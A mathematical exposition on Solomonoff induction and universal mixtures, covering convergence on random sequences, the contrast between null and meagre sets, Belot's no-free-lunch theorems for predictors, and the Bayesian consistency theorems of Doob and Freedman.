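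$M$ might still converge on the symbols that actually occur, and Lattimore and Hutter needed a much longer proof by contradiction to rule this out. They assume that $M$'s probability for each symbol of α tends to 1/2, then subtract half of the contribution that Hutter and Muchnik's ν makes to $M$. The remainder is still a universal mixture, but it assigns the last 1 in every run of 1s a probability that exceeds 1/2 by a fixed margin. Lattimore and Hutter use this excess to encode α in two other sequences, one with noticeably more than half 1s at infinitely many lengths and one with almost no 1s. Both sequences can therefore be compressed, and at some lengths they yield a description of α's first $n$ symbols that is much shorter than $n$ bits, which is impossible for a random sequence.

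The exceptional set of a universal mixture thus has probability zero under the fair coin, yet it contains a sequence that passes every effective test. This sequence fails a stronger kind of test, because one could compute α with an oracle for the halting problem, a device that reveals whether any given program ever stops. A sequence is 2-random if it passes all tests that can use such an oracle. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal semimeasure converges on all 2-random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik showed that $M$ also converges on some sequences that are not Martin-Löf random.

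Some universal semimeasures are not mixtures, and Lattimore and Hutter left open whether any of these converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence. In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extended an argument by Hutter and Muchnik, and another by Lattimore and Hutter, from the fair coin to computable sources that satisfy a boundedness assumption. Some assumption is necessary because if a source always emits the same computable sequence, that sequence is the only one random for that source, and $M$ learns to predict it.

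### A less ambitious mixture that succeeds

Hutter and Muchnik also constructed a predictor $W$ that converges to every computable source μ on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for μ. Like $M$, $W$ is lower semicomputable and dominates all computable measures. It is not universal, because it does not dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

The proof measures errors by the Hellinger distance between two sets of next-symbol probabilities,

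$$h_t = \sum_a \Big(\sqrt{\nu(a \mid x_{<t})} - \sqrt{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}\Big)^2.$$

If ν dominates μ with weight $w$, the expected sum of these distances is at most $\ln(1/w)$, the same bound as for relative entropy. Hutter and Muchnik also proved that the sum exceeds $\ln(1/w) + c$ with probability at most $e^{-c/2}$. For example, with $w = 2^{-20}$ and $c = 10$, the probability that the sum exceeds 23.86 is below 1%.

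The step from expectations to single sequences uses the fact that a nonnegative, lower semicomputable quantity with a finite expectation is finite on every Martin-Löf random sequence. By Markov's inequality, the quantity exceeds $2^k$ times its expectation with probability at most $2^{-k}$, and a program can detect when it does, so the sequences on which it is infinite fail a Martin-Löf test. The sum of Hellinger distances between μ and a computable predictor is such a quantity. The corresponding sum for $M$ need not be lower semicomputable, because $M$'s predictions are not computable.

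They first apply this to $D$, the mixture of all computable measures, in which the $i$-th entry on the list of semimeasures has weight $i^{-6}2^{-i}$ if it is a measure and zero otherwise. $D$ is not computable either, but the partial mixture of the measures among the first $k$ entries is, because some program contains the finite list of entries to include, even if nobody can find out which program it is. Once $k$ is large enough for the partial mixture to include μ, its total distance from μ is finite on every random sequence. Each later measure changes the predictions only slightly. Hellinger distance obeys an approximate triangle inequality, so adding up these changes shows that the total distance between μ and $D$ is also finite. The weights fall so quickly because describing the $k$-th partial mixture takes about $k$ bits, which can multiply the bound on a random sequence by $2^k$.

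The plain mixture of computable measures, $D$, converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, whereas every universal mixture fails to converge on some. This strengthens Sterkenburg's case for returning to $D$.

$W$ recovers lower semicomputability by admitting semimeasures step by step. A program uses a semimeasure's values on strings up to length $n$ only after verifying that the values at length $n$ sum to more than $1 - 1/n$. A true measure passes this check at every length. Any other semimeasure eventually fails it, and from then on contributes nothing to the predictions. Hutter and Muchnik's ν fails because its total probability at every length is the chance that a fair coin produces a sequence to the left of α, which is less than 1.

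These small weights loosen the bound on the expected errors. The 1,000th entry on the list has a weight of about $2^{-1060}$ in $W$, so the bound on its expected sum of squared errors is about 367. A universal mixture with weights $1/(k(k+1))$ would give the same entry a weight of about $2^{-20}$, which lowers the bound to 6.9. Hutter and Muchnik could not establish any rate at which $W$ approaches $D$ on individual random sequences.

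### Which randomness a convergence theorem needs

One can also start from a convergence theorem and look for the kind of randomness that picks out exactly the sequences on which it holds. Much of this work concerns Lévy's upward theorem, which involves a single measure μ, both the agent's prior and the source of the data. Let $f$ be a quantity that depends on the whole sequence, such as 1 if some event occurs and 0 if it does not. If $f$ has a finite expectation, then with μ-probability one

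$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f \mid x_{1:n}] \to f(x).$$

For every sequence of probability zero, convergence fails for some $f$. If $f$ is 1 on that sequence and 0 elsewhere, its conditional expectation along the sequence is always 0, while its true value there is 1. The question of convergence on individual sequences therefore makes sense only for a restricted class of quantities $f$.

Claus-Peter Schnorr argued in the 1970s that Martin-Löf's tests are not effective enough, since the probability of the strings they list may not be computable. In a Schnorr test, that probability must be computable. There are fewer such tests, so more sequences pass them all and count as Schnorr random. Simon Huttegger, Sean Walsh and Francesca Zaffora Blando proved the matching theorem in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024). For a computable prior that gives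 every string positive probability, the Schnorr random sequences are exactly those on which Lévy's convergence holds for every nonnegative, lower semicomputable $f$ with a computable expectation.

If the expectation is finite but not computable, even Martin-Löf randomness is too weak. The sequence α is again an example. Under a fair coin, the conditional probability that the data lie to the left of α, given the first $n$ symbols of α, is the number with binary expansion $0.\alpha_{n+1}\alpha_{n+2}\ldots$. This is at least 1/2 whenever the next symbol is 1, so it does not tend to 0, which is the true value on α because α does not lie to the left of itself. Miyabe, André Nies and Jing Zhang showed in 2016 that the right notion for the fair coin in this case is density randomness. A Martin-Löf random sequence is density random if, for every event that holds on the sequence and whose failure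 a program could eventually detect, the conditional probability tends to 1.

The 2024 paper also studies when a computable rate of convergence exists. For binary data and an $f$ of the kind that matches Schnorr randomness, a direct argument shows that one does. A program can find approximations $f_k$ that depend on only the first $m(k)$ symbols and differ from $f$ by at most $4^{-k}$ on average. By Doob's maximal inequality, the conditional expectation of $|f - f_k|$ ever exceeds $2^{-k}$ with probability at most $2^{-k}$. With suitable thresholds, these events form a Schnorr test, so only finitely many of them occur on a Schnorr random sequence. For every other $k$, the agent's estimate stays within $2 \cdot 2^{-k}$ of the truth from step $m(k)$ onwards. The function $m$ is computable, but the finitely many exceptions depend on the sequence, so the agent cannot tell from the data when the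 rate begins to apply. $M$ has no such computable rate, even on the sequence 1111….

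## Null sets and meagre sets

The theorems so far allow a predictor to fail on a null set, which is negligible because the source gives it probability zero. A set of sequences can also be negligible in a topological sense, called meagre, which doesn't involve probabilities. The two senses often differ, so a property can hold for almost all sequences in one sense and almost none in the other.

### Nowhere dense, meagre and comeagre

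A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every string can be extended to one that no sequence in the set begins with. For example, the sequences that never contain 0110 form a nowhere dense set, because adding 0110 to any string gives one that none of them begins with. A set containing a single sequence is also nowhere dense, because any string can be extended to one that the sequence doesn't begin with.

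A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. The sequences with only finitely many 1s form a meagre set, because there are countably many of them. This set is not nowhere dense, since any finite string can be followed by 0s forever. The complement of a meagre set is comeagre, and a property is generic if it holds on a comeagre set.

Subsets and countable unions of meagre sets are meagre, just as subsets and countable unions of null sets are null. René Baire, who introduced meagre sets in 1899 as sets "of first category", proved that the whole space is not meagre. Without this result, the notion would be of little use. For binary sequences, his category theorem says that the set of sequences beginning with a given string $w$ is never meagre. Given any nowhere dense sets $A_1, A_2, \dots$, we can extend $w$ to a string that no sequence in $A_1$ begins with, extend that to a string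 that no sequence in $A_2$ begins with, and so on. The resulting sequence begins with $w$ and lies in none of the sets, so their union cannot contain every sequence beginning with $w$.

It follows that no set is both meagre and comeagre. Some sets are neither, such as the set of sequences that begin with 0.

### The Banach–Mazur game

Stanisław Mazur invented a game that makes this notion of smallness easier to picture. Two players take turns extending a string by one or more symbols. The first player wins if the resulting infinite sequence is in a given set $S$, and otherwise the second player wins. Stefan Banach showed that the second player has a winning strategy exactly when $S$ is meagre.

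One direction repeats Baire's argument. If $S$ is the union of nowhere dense sets $A_1, A_2, \dots$, the second player uses the $k$-th turn to rule out $A_k$.

*Measure and Category* (Oxtoby, 1971) proves the converse for a version of the game played with intervals, and there is a short argument for strings. Suppose the second player follows a winning strategy. For each position in which the first player is to move, let $N$ be the set of sequences $x$ that begin with the current string but, whatever the first player adds, do not begin with the string after the second player's reply. Each $N$ is nowhere dense, because the first player could move to any longer string, and no sequence in $N$ begins with the string after the reply. There are countably many possible positions, so the union of these sets is meagre. If $x$ is in none of them, the first player can always move so that the string after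 the reply is still a prefix of $x$. The game then produces $x$, and since the second player's strategy wins, $x$ is not in $S$. So $S$ is contained in the union and is therefore meagre.

The first player has a winning strategy exactly when there is a string such that $S$ contains all but a meagre set of the sequences that begin with it. The first player opens with that string and then plays as the second player would. For some very irregular sets neither player has a winning strategy, but this section uses no such sets.

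In Mazur's game, a player can add a string long enough to outweigh everything that came before it. If each player could instead add only one symbol per turn, the first player could keep the frequency of 1s at 1/2 or above by always playing 1.

### A set that is null and comeagre

Even a nowhere dense set can have high probability. Divide a sequence into consecutive blocks of lengths 11, 12, 13 and so on, and consider the sequences in which no block consists entirely of 0s. This set is nowhere dense because any finite string can be extended to include a whole block of 0s. Yet a fair coin produces a sequence in this set with probability about 0.999.

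Oxtoby proves that the disagreement can be complete, and his proof adapts easily to sequences. List all finite strings as $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and let $d_i$ be the sequence that begins with $s_i$ and continues with 0s forever. These sequences form a countable dense set, which means that every string is a prefix of at least one of them. For each $k$, let $U_k$ be the set of sequences that share their first $i+k$ symbols with $d_i$ for at least one $i$. Under a fair coin,

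$$\mu(U_k) \le \sum_{i \ge 1} 2^{-(i+k)} = 2^{-k}.$$

Let $G$ be the set of sequences that belong to every $U_k$. Its probability is at most $2^{-k}$ for every $k$, so $G$ has probability zero. Any string $s_i$ can be extended, by following $d_i$ for long enough, to a string whose continuations all lie in $U_k$. The complement of each $U_k$ is therefore nowhere dense, and $G$ is comeagre. The space splits into the null set $G$ and its complement, which is meagre and has probability one.

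A program can list the strings that define each $U_k$, so these sets form a Martin-Löf test. Every Martin-Löf random sequence passes the test and so lies outside $G$. This proves the earlier claim that the random sequences form a meagre set.

A similar split exists for every source. A source can give positive probability to at most countably many sequences, but uncountably many sequences begin with any given string, so each $d_i$ can be chosen to have probability zero. The probabilities of its prefixes then tend to zero, so a long enough prefix has probability at most $2^{-(i+k)}$. Every probability measure on sequences therefore gives probability one to some meagre set. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) states this for a wide range of spaces and concludes that in a sense every Bayesian prior contains a strong bias that no evidence can remove.

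A single comeagre set can be null for all computable sources at once. Applying the construction to a mixture of all these sources, with weights rescaled to sum to 1, produces such a set. Because the mixture dominates every computable source, any set that is null under the mixture is also null under each source. Solomonoff's theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the sequences in this set under any computable source.

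### The law of large numbers

The frequency of 1s in a sequence of fair coin flips converges to 1/2 with probability one, by the strong law of large numbers, but the set of sequences for which this happens is meagre.

Start with any 10 bits and append 990 zeros. At most 1% of the first 1,000 bits are then 1s. Append 99,000 ones, and at least 99% of the first 100,000 bits are 1s. Another 9,900,000 zeros bring the frequency back to 1% or less. In the Banach–Mazur game the second player can do this whatever the first player adds. On the $k$-th turn, the second player appends enough 0s to bring the frequency below $1/k$ and then enough 1s to bring it above $1 - 1/k$. This strategy defeats a first player who aims for any other behaviour, so generically

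$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_n}{n} = 1.$$

Calude and Zamfirescu proved this in 1999 using the game. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues prove a more general theorem directly. The theorem's main condition is that, wherever a process has been so far, it can still reach each of certain target regions in finite time, regardless of the probability of doing so.

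The sequences in which the frequency of 1s converges therefore form a meagre set. By the strong law of large numbers, every coin gives this set probability one. Laplace's rule does too, because it is a mixture of coins of different biases.

Random and generic sequences share some properties. For example, every finite string appears infinitely often, both with probability one under a fair coin and generically. The lecture notes *Measure and category* (Tel Aviv University, 2013) use this kind of agreement to lead up to a case where the two notions differ. For a fair coin, the probability that $n$ zeros immediately follow position $n$ is $2^{-n}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one this happens for only finitely many $n$. Generically it happens for infinitely many $n$, since the second player can add $n$ zeros to a string of any length $n$.

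| | Fair coin, with probability one | Generically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every finite string appears infinitely often | Yes | Yes |
| Frequency of 1s | Converges to 1/2 | Swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 |
| $n$ zeros follow position $n$ | For finitely many $n$ | For infinitely many $n$ |
| Martin-Löf random for the fair coin | Yes | No |

No sequence has every generic property, because for any particular sequence $x$, being different from $x$ is generic. Being different from $x$ also has probability one under a fair coin, so no sequence has every property that holds with probability one.

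### What each notion depends on

Whether a set is null depends on the source. The set of sequences in which the frequency of 1s converges to 1/2 has probability one under a fair coin and probability zero under a coin that lands on 1 with probability 3/4. The set is meagre whichever coin is used.

Whether a set is meagre depends only on the topology, that is, on which sequences count as close to one another. Belot counts this as an advantage, since any continuous deformation with a continuous inverse maps meagre sets to meagre sets but may not preserve null sets. His example is the Cantor set, the numbers between 0 and 1 that have a base-three expansion without the digit 1. This set has length zero, but stretching and compressing the interval can turn it into a set of length one-half that is still nowhere dense.

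In the usual topology, two sequences are close if they share a long prefix. Calude, Marcus and Staiger (2003) define a different topology in *A topological characterization of random sequences*. They count only the shared prefixes that belong to $U$, the set of all strings listed by a universal Martin-Löf test, which every non-random sequence fails. Two different binary sequences that share $m$ such prefixes are at distance $2^{1-m}$. If no list contains both a string and one of its extensions, a random sequence has only finitely many prefixes in $U$, so no other sequence can come arbitrarily close to it. In this topology, the non-random sequences are nowhere dense and the law of large numbers holds generically.

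This shows that category depends on the choice of topology, but it does little to reconcile category with probability in general, because the new topology is built from tests for the fair coin. The new topology also loses a useful feature of the usual one, in which a set is open if every sequence in it has a finite prefix that establishes its membership. In the new topology, the set containing just one random sequence is open, although no finite amount of data could establish that this is the sequence being observed.

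Set theory alone gives no reason to prefer either notion. Wacław Sierpiński and Paul Erdős showed that if the continuum hypothesis holds (no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real line), there is a one-to-one map of the real line onto itself that exchanges null sets and meagre sets. Under this hypothesis, any theorem about null sets that otherwise uses only set-theoretic terms therefore remains true with "meagre" in place of "null", and vice versa.

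### Comparing sets of computable sequences

Ordinary category cannot compare sets of computable sequences, because there are only countably many such sequences and every countable set is meagre. The computable sequences are meagre even when they are treated as a space of their own. For example, the computable sequences that are eventually all 0s and those that are not form two countably infinite sets. Both contain continuations of every finite string, so both are dense. Belot cites a theorem of Sierpiński that any two countable dense sets of binary sequences are topologically equivalent, so topology alone cannot show that either set is larger.

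*On the Size of Sets of Computable Functions* (Mehlhorn, 1973) introduced a finer notion, which Belot adapts to binary sequences. A set $A$ of computable sequences is effectively meagre if it is a union of sets $A_0, A_1, \dots$ for which a single program $F$, given any number $n$ and string $w$, returns an extension $F(n, w)$ of $w$ that no sequence in $A_n$ begins with. For example, the set of sequences that end in 0s is effectively meagre. Let $A_n$ contain those with no 1 after position $n$. The program pads $w$ with 0s to length $n$ if it is shorter, and then adds a 1.

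The set of all computable sequences is not. Given $F$, start with any string $w_0$ and let

$$w_{k+1} = F(k, w_k)\,0.$$

This produces a computable sequence that lies in none of the sets $A_k$, so Baire's theorem still holds in this setting. The set of computable sequences is a countable union of singletons, but ruling the sequences out one by one would require a program that computes each of them in turn. A diagonal argument like the one against listing the computable measures shows that no such program exists.

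The game also has an effective version. According to Belot, Lisagor proved that a set of computable sequences is effectively meagre exactly when the second player has a computable winning strategy. One can use this to show that some rather special-looking sets, such as the set of self-describing sequences, are not effectively meagre. Given a numbering of all programs, a sequence is self-describing if it begins with $k$ ones and a zero and program $k$ computes it. Fortnow and colleagues used the following argument. Suppose the second player uses a computable strategy, and the first player opens with $k$ ones and a zero and then plays 0 on every turn. For each $k$, the outcome is a computable sequence. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows programs to refer to their own number, there is a $k$ for which program $k$ computes this outcome. The outcome is then self-describing, so the first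 player wins.

By contrast, Mehlhorn showed that the functions computable within a given resource bound form an effectively meagre set. *Relativized topological size of sets of partial recursive functions* (Calude, 1991) describes a similar result in a related topology.

### Whether comeagre means typical

Topologists and analysts routinely call a property typical if it holds on a comeagre set. For example, a typical continuous function has no derivative anywhere. Belot defends this usage for learning problems, where the possible hypotheses usually have a natural topology but no natural probability measure. A learner who does not know the source can't use its probabilities to decide which sequences are negligible. The Banach–Mazur game adds intuitive support, since the second player can keep the outcome out of any given meagre set however the first player moves.

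The law of large numbers is the main evidence against this reading. Cisewski and colleagues consider the requirement that every meagre set receive probability zero. Anyone who met this requirement would be certain in advance that the frequency of 1s will keep swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and no observation of positive probability could change their mind. Nobody can meet the requirement in full, because every probability measure gives some meagre set probability one.

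A real number that is typical in the sense of category is also very unusual in how closely fractions approximate it. A Liouville number is an irrational number that, for every $n$, lies within $1/q^n$ of some fraction with denominator $q > 1$. An example is $0.110001000\ldots$, which has 1s at the factorial positions 1, 2, 6, 24, and so on. Oxtoby shows that the Liouville numbers form a comeagre set with length zero and even Hausdorff dimension zero.

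Calling a comeagre set "typical" does not mean that its members occur often. If a predictor fails on a comeagre set, every finite string of data has continuations on which it fails, and an opponent who can add long enough strings can produce one. This failure matters when someone chooses the data to defeat the predictor, but it can still have probability zero when the data come from a fair coin.

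## How many sources and priors allow learning

For every predictor, the sources it fails to learn form a comeagre set. Belot proved this in 2020, along with similar results for rules that guess symbols outright. These are "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. Some such theorems compare methods by their average performance, so they depend on a choice of probability measure over problems. Belot compares a method's successes and failures by counting them or by Baire category, which requires only a topology.

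### Rules that guess the next symbol

A rule that guesses the next symbol after every finite string succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. If its last mistake on a sequence comes at step $n$, the first $n$ symbols determine all the others, because each later symbol is whatever the rule guesses. There are only countably many finite strings, so the rule succeeds on only countably many sequences. There are also only countably many computable rules, so the set of sequences on which at least one of them succeeds is countable.

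Reversing every guess gives another rule, the first one's "evil twin". At each step exactly one of the two is right, so they never succeed on the same sequence. By Sierpiński's theorem on countable dense sets, their sets of successes are topologically equivalent. If the original rule predicts that patterns will continue and its twin predicts that they will break, there is therefore no topological reason to prefer the original. Some formal learning theorists prefer it because they hold that a good method should avoid needless changes of mind, and in some settings they have linked counter-inductive guessing to such changes.

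For every rule there is also one that succeeds on strictly more sequences. Suppose a rule $A$ fails on a sequence $x$. A new rule can follow $A$ until the first mistake, then guess the symbols of $x$ until the next mistake, then return to $A$, and so on. If the data are $x$, or any sequence on which $A$ succeeds, the new rule eventually settles on one of these two methods and makes no more mistakes. The same construction can add any countable list of sequences. In 1963, Hilary Putnam concluded from a result of this kind that there cannot be a cleverest learning machine.

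We can relax the criterion by allowing infinitely many mistakes, as long as the fraction of wrong guesses tends to zero. The rule that always guesses 1 then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, including every sequence whose 0s occur only at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. But the set of sequences on which any given rule succeeds is still meagre. In the Banach–Mazur game, the second player can double the length of the string on each turn using only symbols that the rule guesses wrong, so at least half of the guesses are wrong after each of these turns. By adding more of these symbols, the second player can push the fraction of correct guesses below 1%. The set therefore remains meagre even if the rule only has to be right 1% of the time in the long run.

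### Why a predictor learns few sources

Guessing outright is a poor way to learn about a random source, so we now return to predictors that give probabilities. Let ρ be a predictor that gives every string positive probability. We say that ρ learns a source if, with probability one, it meets Lehrer and Smorodinsky's criterion, which is the most lenient and allows large errors at a vanishing fraction of steps.

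Belot's proof uses the weak topology, in which two sources are close if they give similar probabilities to all strings up to some long length. A finite specification consists of a length $k$, a list of probabilities for the strings of that length that sum to 1, and a tolerance ε. A source meets the specification if it gives each of these strings a probability within ε of the listed one. A set of sources is nowhere dense if one can tighten every specification to one that no source in the set meets.

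The main step tightens a specification so that ρ's next prediction is badly wrong. First adjust the listed probabilities slightly, within the tolerance, so that they are all positive. For each string $w$ of length $k$, let $s$ be a symbol that ρ gives probability at most 1/2 after $w$. There is always such a symbol, because the two probabilities sum to 1. Now divide $w$'s probability so that

$$\mu(ws) = \tfrac{9}{10}\,\mu(w), \qquad\text{while}\qquad \rho(s \mid w) \le \tfrac12.$$

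The other continuation gets the remaining tenth. This yields a list of probabilities for the strings of length $k+1$. If the new tolerance is small enough, every source that meets the new specification also meets the old one and gives $s$ a probability above 4/5 after $w$. The predictor's error at that step therefore exceeds 3/10, whatever the first $k$ symbols were. We call such a step bad.

Repeating the construction $k+n$ times makes every step from $k+1$ to $2k+n$ bad. Even if ρ predicted the first $k$ steps perfectly, more than half of the steps so far are bad at each of the times $2k+1, \dots, 2k+n$.

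Let $A_n$ be the set of sources for which bad steps are in the majority at fewer than $n$ times. We have tightened an arbitrary specification to one that no source in $A_n$ meets, so $A_n$ is nowhere dense. If ρ learns a source, bad steps are in the majority only finitely often, so the source belongs to some $A_n$. So the sources that ρ learns all lie in the union of these sets, which is meagre.

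Against Laplace's rule, for example, the construction gives a source that assigns probability 9/10 to whichever symbol has occurred less often so far. The frequency of 1s and the rule's prediction both stay close to 1/2, but the true probability of a 1 is always 9/10 or 1/10.

### Evil twins and better predictors

Applying the construction at every step, starting from the empty string, produces a source that is also a predictor, called ρ's evil twin, ρ†. After every string, ρ† gives probability 9/10 to a symbol that ρ gives at most 1/2, so their predictions differ by at least 2/5. Under any source, the true probability of that symbol is therefore at least 1/5 away from one of the two predictions. A predictor that learns a source makes errors this large at only a vanishing fraction of steps. Since at least one of the two makes such an error at every step, they learn disjoint sets of sources.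 For example, the evil twin of the normalised universal mixture learns itself but no computable source.

For any finite specification, each predictor ρ nevertheless learns some of the sources that meet it. One can choose the probabilities of the strings of length $k$ freely and then let the source follow ρ's next-symbol probabilities. Such a source is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ, so ρ merges with it strongly. Varying the initial probabilities gives uncountably many such sources. A finite specification therefore guarantees neither that ρ will learn the source nor that it will fail to.

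For strong merging, it is easy to improve on a given predictor. If ρ fails to learn some or all of the sources $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the mixture

$$\rho^* = \tfrac12\,\rho + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \ge 1} 2^{-i}\lambda_i$$

learns all of them and everything that ρ learns, because absolute continuity with respect to ρ implies absolute continuity with respect to $\rho^*$. Mixing is less reliable for weak merging. If ρ merges weakly with a source, Lehrer and Smorodinsky showed that a mixture of ρ with any other predictor still learns the source under the most lenient criterion. Daniil Ryabko and Hutter found a case in which the mixture does no better than that: it keeps making large errors for ever, though ever more rarely. Adding a hypothesis can thus make a predictor worse at learning a source that it already learned.

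### What generic sources are like

If $A$ is a meagre set of sequences, then the sources that give $A$ positive probability form a meagre set of sources. To see why, suppose first that $A$ is nowhere dense, and take any specification. For each string on its list, move all of the string's probability to a longer string that no sequence in $A$ begins with. The resulting source gives $A$ probability zero. Now take a new specification that lists the longer strings with these probabilities. If its tolerance is small enough, every source that meets it gives $A$ probability below $1/m$. So the sources that give $A$ probability at least $1/m$ form a nowhere dense set. The result for meagre sets follows by taking countable unions.

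Belot credits Yuichi Noguchi with a separate proof for strong merging. As we saw in the previous section, every predictor ρ gives probability one to some meagre set $A$. A generic source gives $A$ probability zero, so the predictor and the source never merge strongly.

The same argument applies to two people with different priors, because a predictor is itself a possible source. Given any prior, a generic second prior assigns probability one to some event to which the first assigns probability zero. Belot proves that two such predictors never both strongly learn the same source. Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico argued in 1997 that generic priors do not even merge weakly.

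Noguchi's *Merging with a set of probability measures* (2015) also characterised the sets of sources with which a single prior can merge weakly. It represents the regularities in a source by "conditioning rules". A set of sources is learnable in this sense exactly when a countable family of these rules eventually generates every source in the set. An uncountable set can therefore be learnable. For example, Laplace's rule learns the coins of every possible bias, which have in common that earlier tosses don't affect the next one. Belot reads Noguchi as suggesting that a predictor might merge weakly with a set of sources that is not meagre. The theorem about errors of vanishing frequency rules this out.

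Generic sources are also very unlike the ones people usually study. The sequences in which the frequency of 1s converges form a meagre set, and a generic source gives this set probability zero. But the frequency converges with probability one for every stationary source, meaning one whose probabilities do not depend on when one starts observing. All stationary sources, including all coins, therefore lie in a single meagre set of sources. Someone who expects a stationary source has little reason to worry that a predictor fails on generic ones. The theorem matters more to someone who claims to assume nothing about the source. Belot concludes that choosing a method of learning amounts to betting on what the world is like.

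### Computable predictors and the universal mixture

When both the learner and the data must be computable, Belot uses Mehlhorn's notion of effectively meagre sets, extended to sources through finite specifications. The proofs above carry over because we can compute from a computable predictor which symbol to make likely. In *On the relative sizes of learnable sets* (1998), Lance Fortnow and colleagues had already shown that, for any computable guessing rule, the computable sequences on which it makes only finitely many mistakes form an effectively meagre set. Belot extended this result to mistakes of vanishing frequency and to predictors.

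Jānis Bārzdiņš had earlier shown that a single computable rule can learn a set of computable sequences if and only if some program can list a collection of computable sequences that includes them all. Equivalently, there must be a common bound on the resources needed to compute the sequences in the set.

These results assume that the rule always answers. A computable rule that may run forever on some strings without answering can learn a set that is not effectively meagre, such as the self-describing sequences from the previous section. The rule guesses 1 until it has seen $k$ ones followed by a zero, then runs program $k$ to obtain each later symbol. It predicts every self-describing sequence. No computable rule that always answers can do this, even if we allow mistakes whose frequency tends to zero.

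The table summarises Belot's results, with a final row for the universal mixture.

| Criterion of success | Size of the set that one method learns | Computable method, computable data | Is there always a strictly better method? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finitely many wrong guesses | Countable | Effectively meagre | Yes |
| Wrong guesses of vanishing frequency | Uncountable, meagre | Effectively meagre | Yes |
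| Strong merging | Uncountable, meagre | Effectively meagre | Yes |
| Weak merging | Uncountable, meagre | Effectively meagre | Mixing may not give one |
| Weak merging, except for errors of vanishing frequency | Uncountable, meagre | Effectively meagre | Belot gives no proof |
| Strong merging, for the normalised universal mixture | Uncountable, meagre; includes every computable source | Not applicable, as the mixture is not computable | Yes |

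The universal mixture merges strongly with every computable source. There are countably many of these, and each one alone is nowhere dense, so together they form a meagre set. The mixture also learns uncountably many incomputable sources. For example, suppose the first symbol is 1 with an incomputable probability $r$, and a fair coin determines all the others. This source gives each string at most twice its probability under the fair coin. The mixture dominates the fair coin, so it dominates this source too.

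Solomonoff's theorem is therefore compatible with Belot's. The mixture learns every source in a countable class and fails on a comeagre set of sources outside that class. Although the computable sources are meagre, they are dense, so at least one of them meets any given finite specification.

The theorem about computable predictors does not apply to the mixture either, because the mixture's predictions are only limit computable. The theorem says that no computable predictor learns every computable source. Sterkenburg proves it with a short version of Putnam's argument, which builds a sequence by always choosing a next symbol that the predictor gives probability at most 1/2. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence. Belot also considers predictors whose next-symbol probabilities a program can approximate from below, and cites a proof by Sterkenburg that none of these learns every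 computable source. The universal mixture is not one of these predictors, because no program can approximate its next-symbol probabilities from below.

### Doob's consistency theorem

So far we have fixed a predictor and asked which sources it learns. Statisticians usually start instead with a family of sources, one for each value of a parameter θ, and a prior over the parameters. The prior is consistent at θ if the posterior concentrates around θ with probability one when the data come from the source with parameter θ.

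Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, a prior is consistent at almost every parameter, meaning all parameters outside a set with prior probability zero. For example, the frequency of 1s in a sequence of coin tosses reveals the coin's bias in the limit, so the infinite sequence determines, with probability one, whether a statement such as "the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6" is true. By Lévy's upward theorem, the agent's probability for this statement converges to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. This happens with probability one when the bias is drawn from the prior and the coin is then tossed, so convergence can fail with positive probability only for a set of biases that has prior probability zero.

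That set may be large in other respects. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) repeats a standard objection that if a prior puts all its weight on a single parameter, the theorem holds, yet the prior is inconsistent at every other parameter. The failure set in Solomonoff's theorem contains sequences and has probability zero under the true source, whereas Doob's contains possible true parameters and is guaranteed probability zero only under the agent's own prior.

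### Freedman's inconsistency theorem

For independent draws with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior is consistent at every parameter if the prior gives positive probability to every open set of parameters. This follows from David Freedman's 1963 result that, for such draws, the posterior is consistent exactly on the prior's support, which consists of the parameters whose neighbourhoods all have positive prior probability.

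The situation changes if each draw can be any whole number, so that the parameter θ is a probability distribution over all the whole numbers. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* describes Freedman's construction of a prior that gives every open set positive probability but is consistent only on a meagre set of parameters. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), some people objected that one had to know the true distribution to construct his counterexample, so it might show only that bad luck is possible. Freedman replied in 1965 by proving that, among all pairs of prior and parameter, those for which the posterior is consistent form a meagre set.

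A prior with two hypotheses illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the true distribution gives the number $k$ probability $2^{-(k+1)}$, for $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. The first hypothesis is the same distribution truncated to $k < 20$. It differs from the truth by about one part in a million and has prior weight 0.999. The second hypothesis gives $k$ probability $0.1 \cdot 0.9^k$, which is badly wrong, and has prior weight 0.001.

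At first the data strongly favour the first hypothesis. After a hundred draws, the posterior weight of the second is typically below $10^{-40}$. But a number of at least 20 appears on average once in 1,048,576 draws. The first hypothesis gives such a number probability zero, so when one appears, its weight drops to zero and the second has weight 1 from then on. The predicted probability of a 0 then falls from about 1/2, which is correct, to 1/10.

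This prior leaves out the truth entirely, so its failure is not surprising. The theorem extends the failure to priors that give every open set positive probability. A proof in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) starts with a distribution η that gives every whole number positive probability. A finite mixture can approximate any prior while giving η a tiny weight and the rest to distributions that each rule out some number. A distribution that rules out no number can approximate any truth. With such a prior and such a truth, the data eliminate every hypothesis except η, as in the example.

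The approximation shows that, for a dense set of pairs of prior and truth, the expected posterior probability of a given neighbourhood of η exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ at some time after step $m$. The set of all such pairs is also open, because the condition concerns finitely many draws and survives small changes to the prior and the truth. The pairs that meet this condition for every $m$, a sequence of ε tending to zero, and countably many distributions η and neighbourhoods therefore form a comeagre set. For each pair in this set, the expected posterior probability of every nonempty open set of parameters comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, so the agent keeps becoming nearly certain of one region and later of another, and never settles on the truth.

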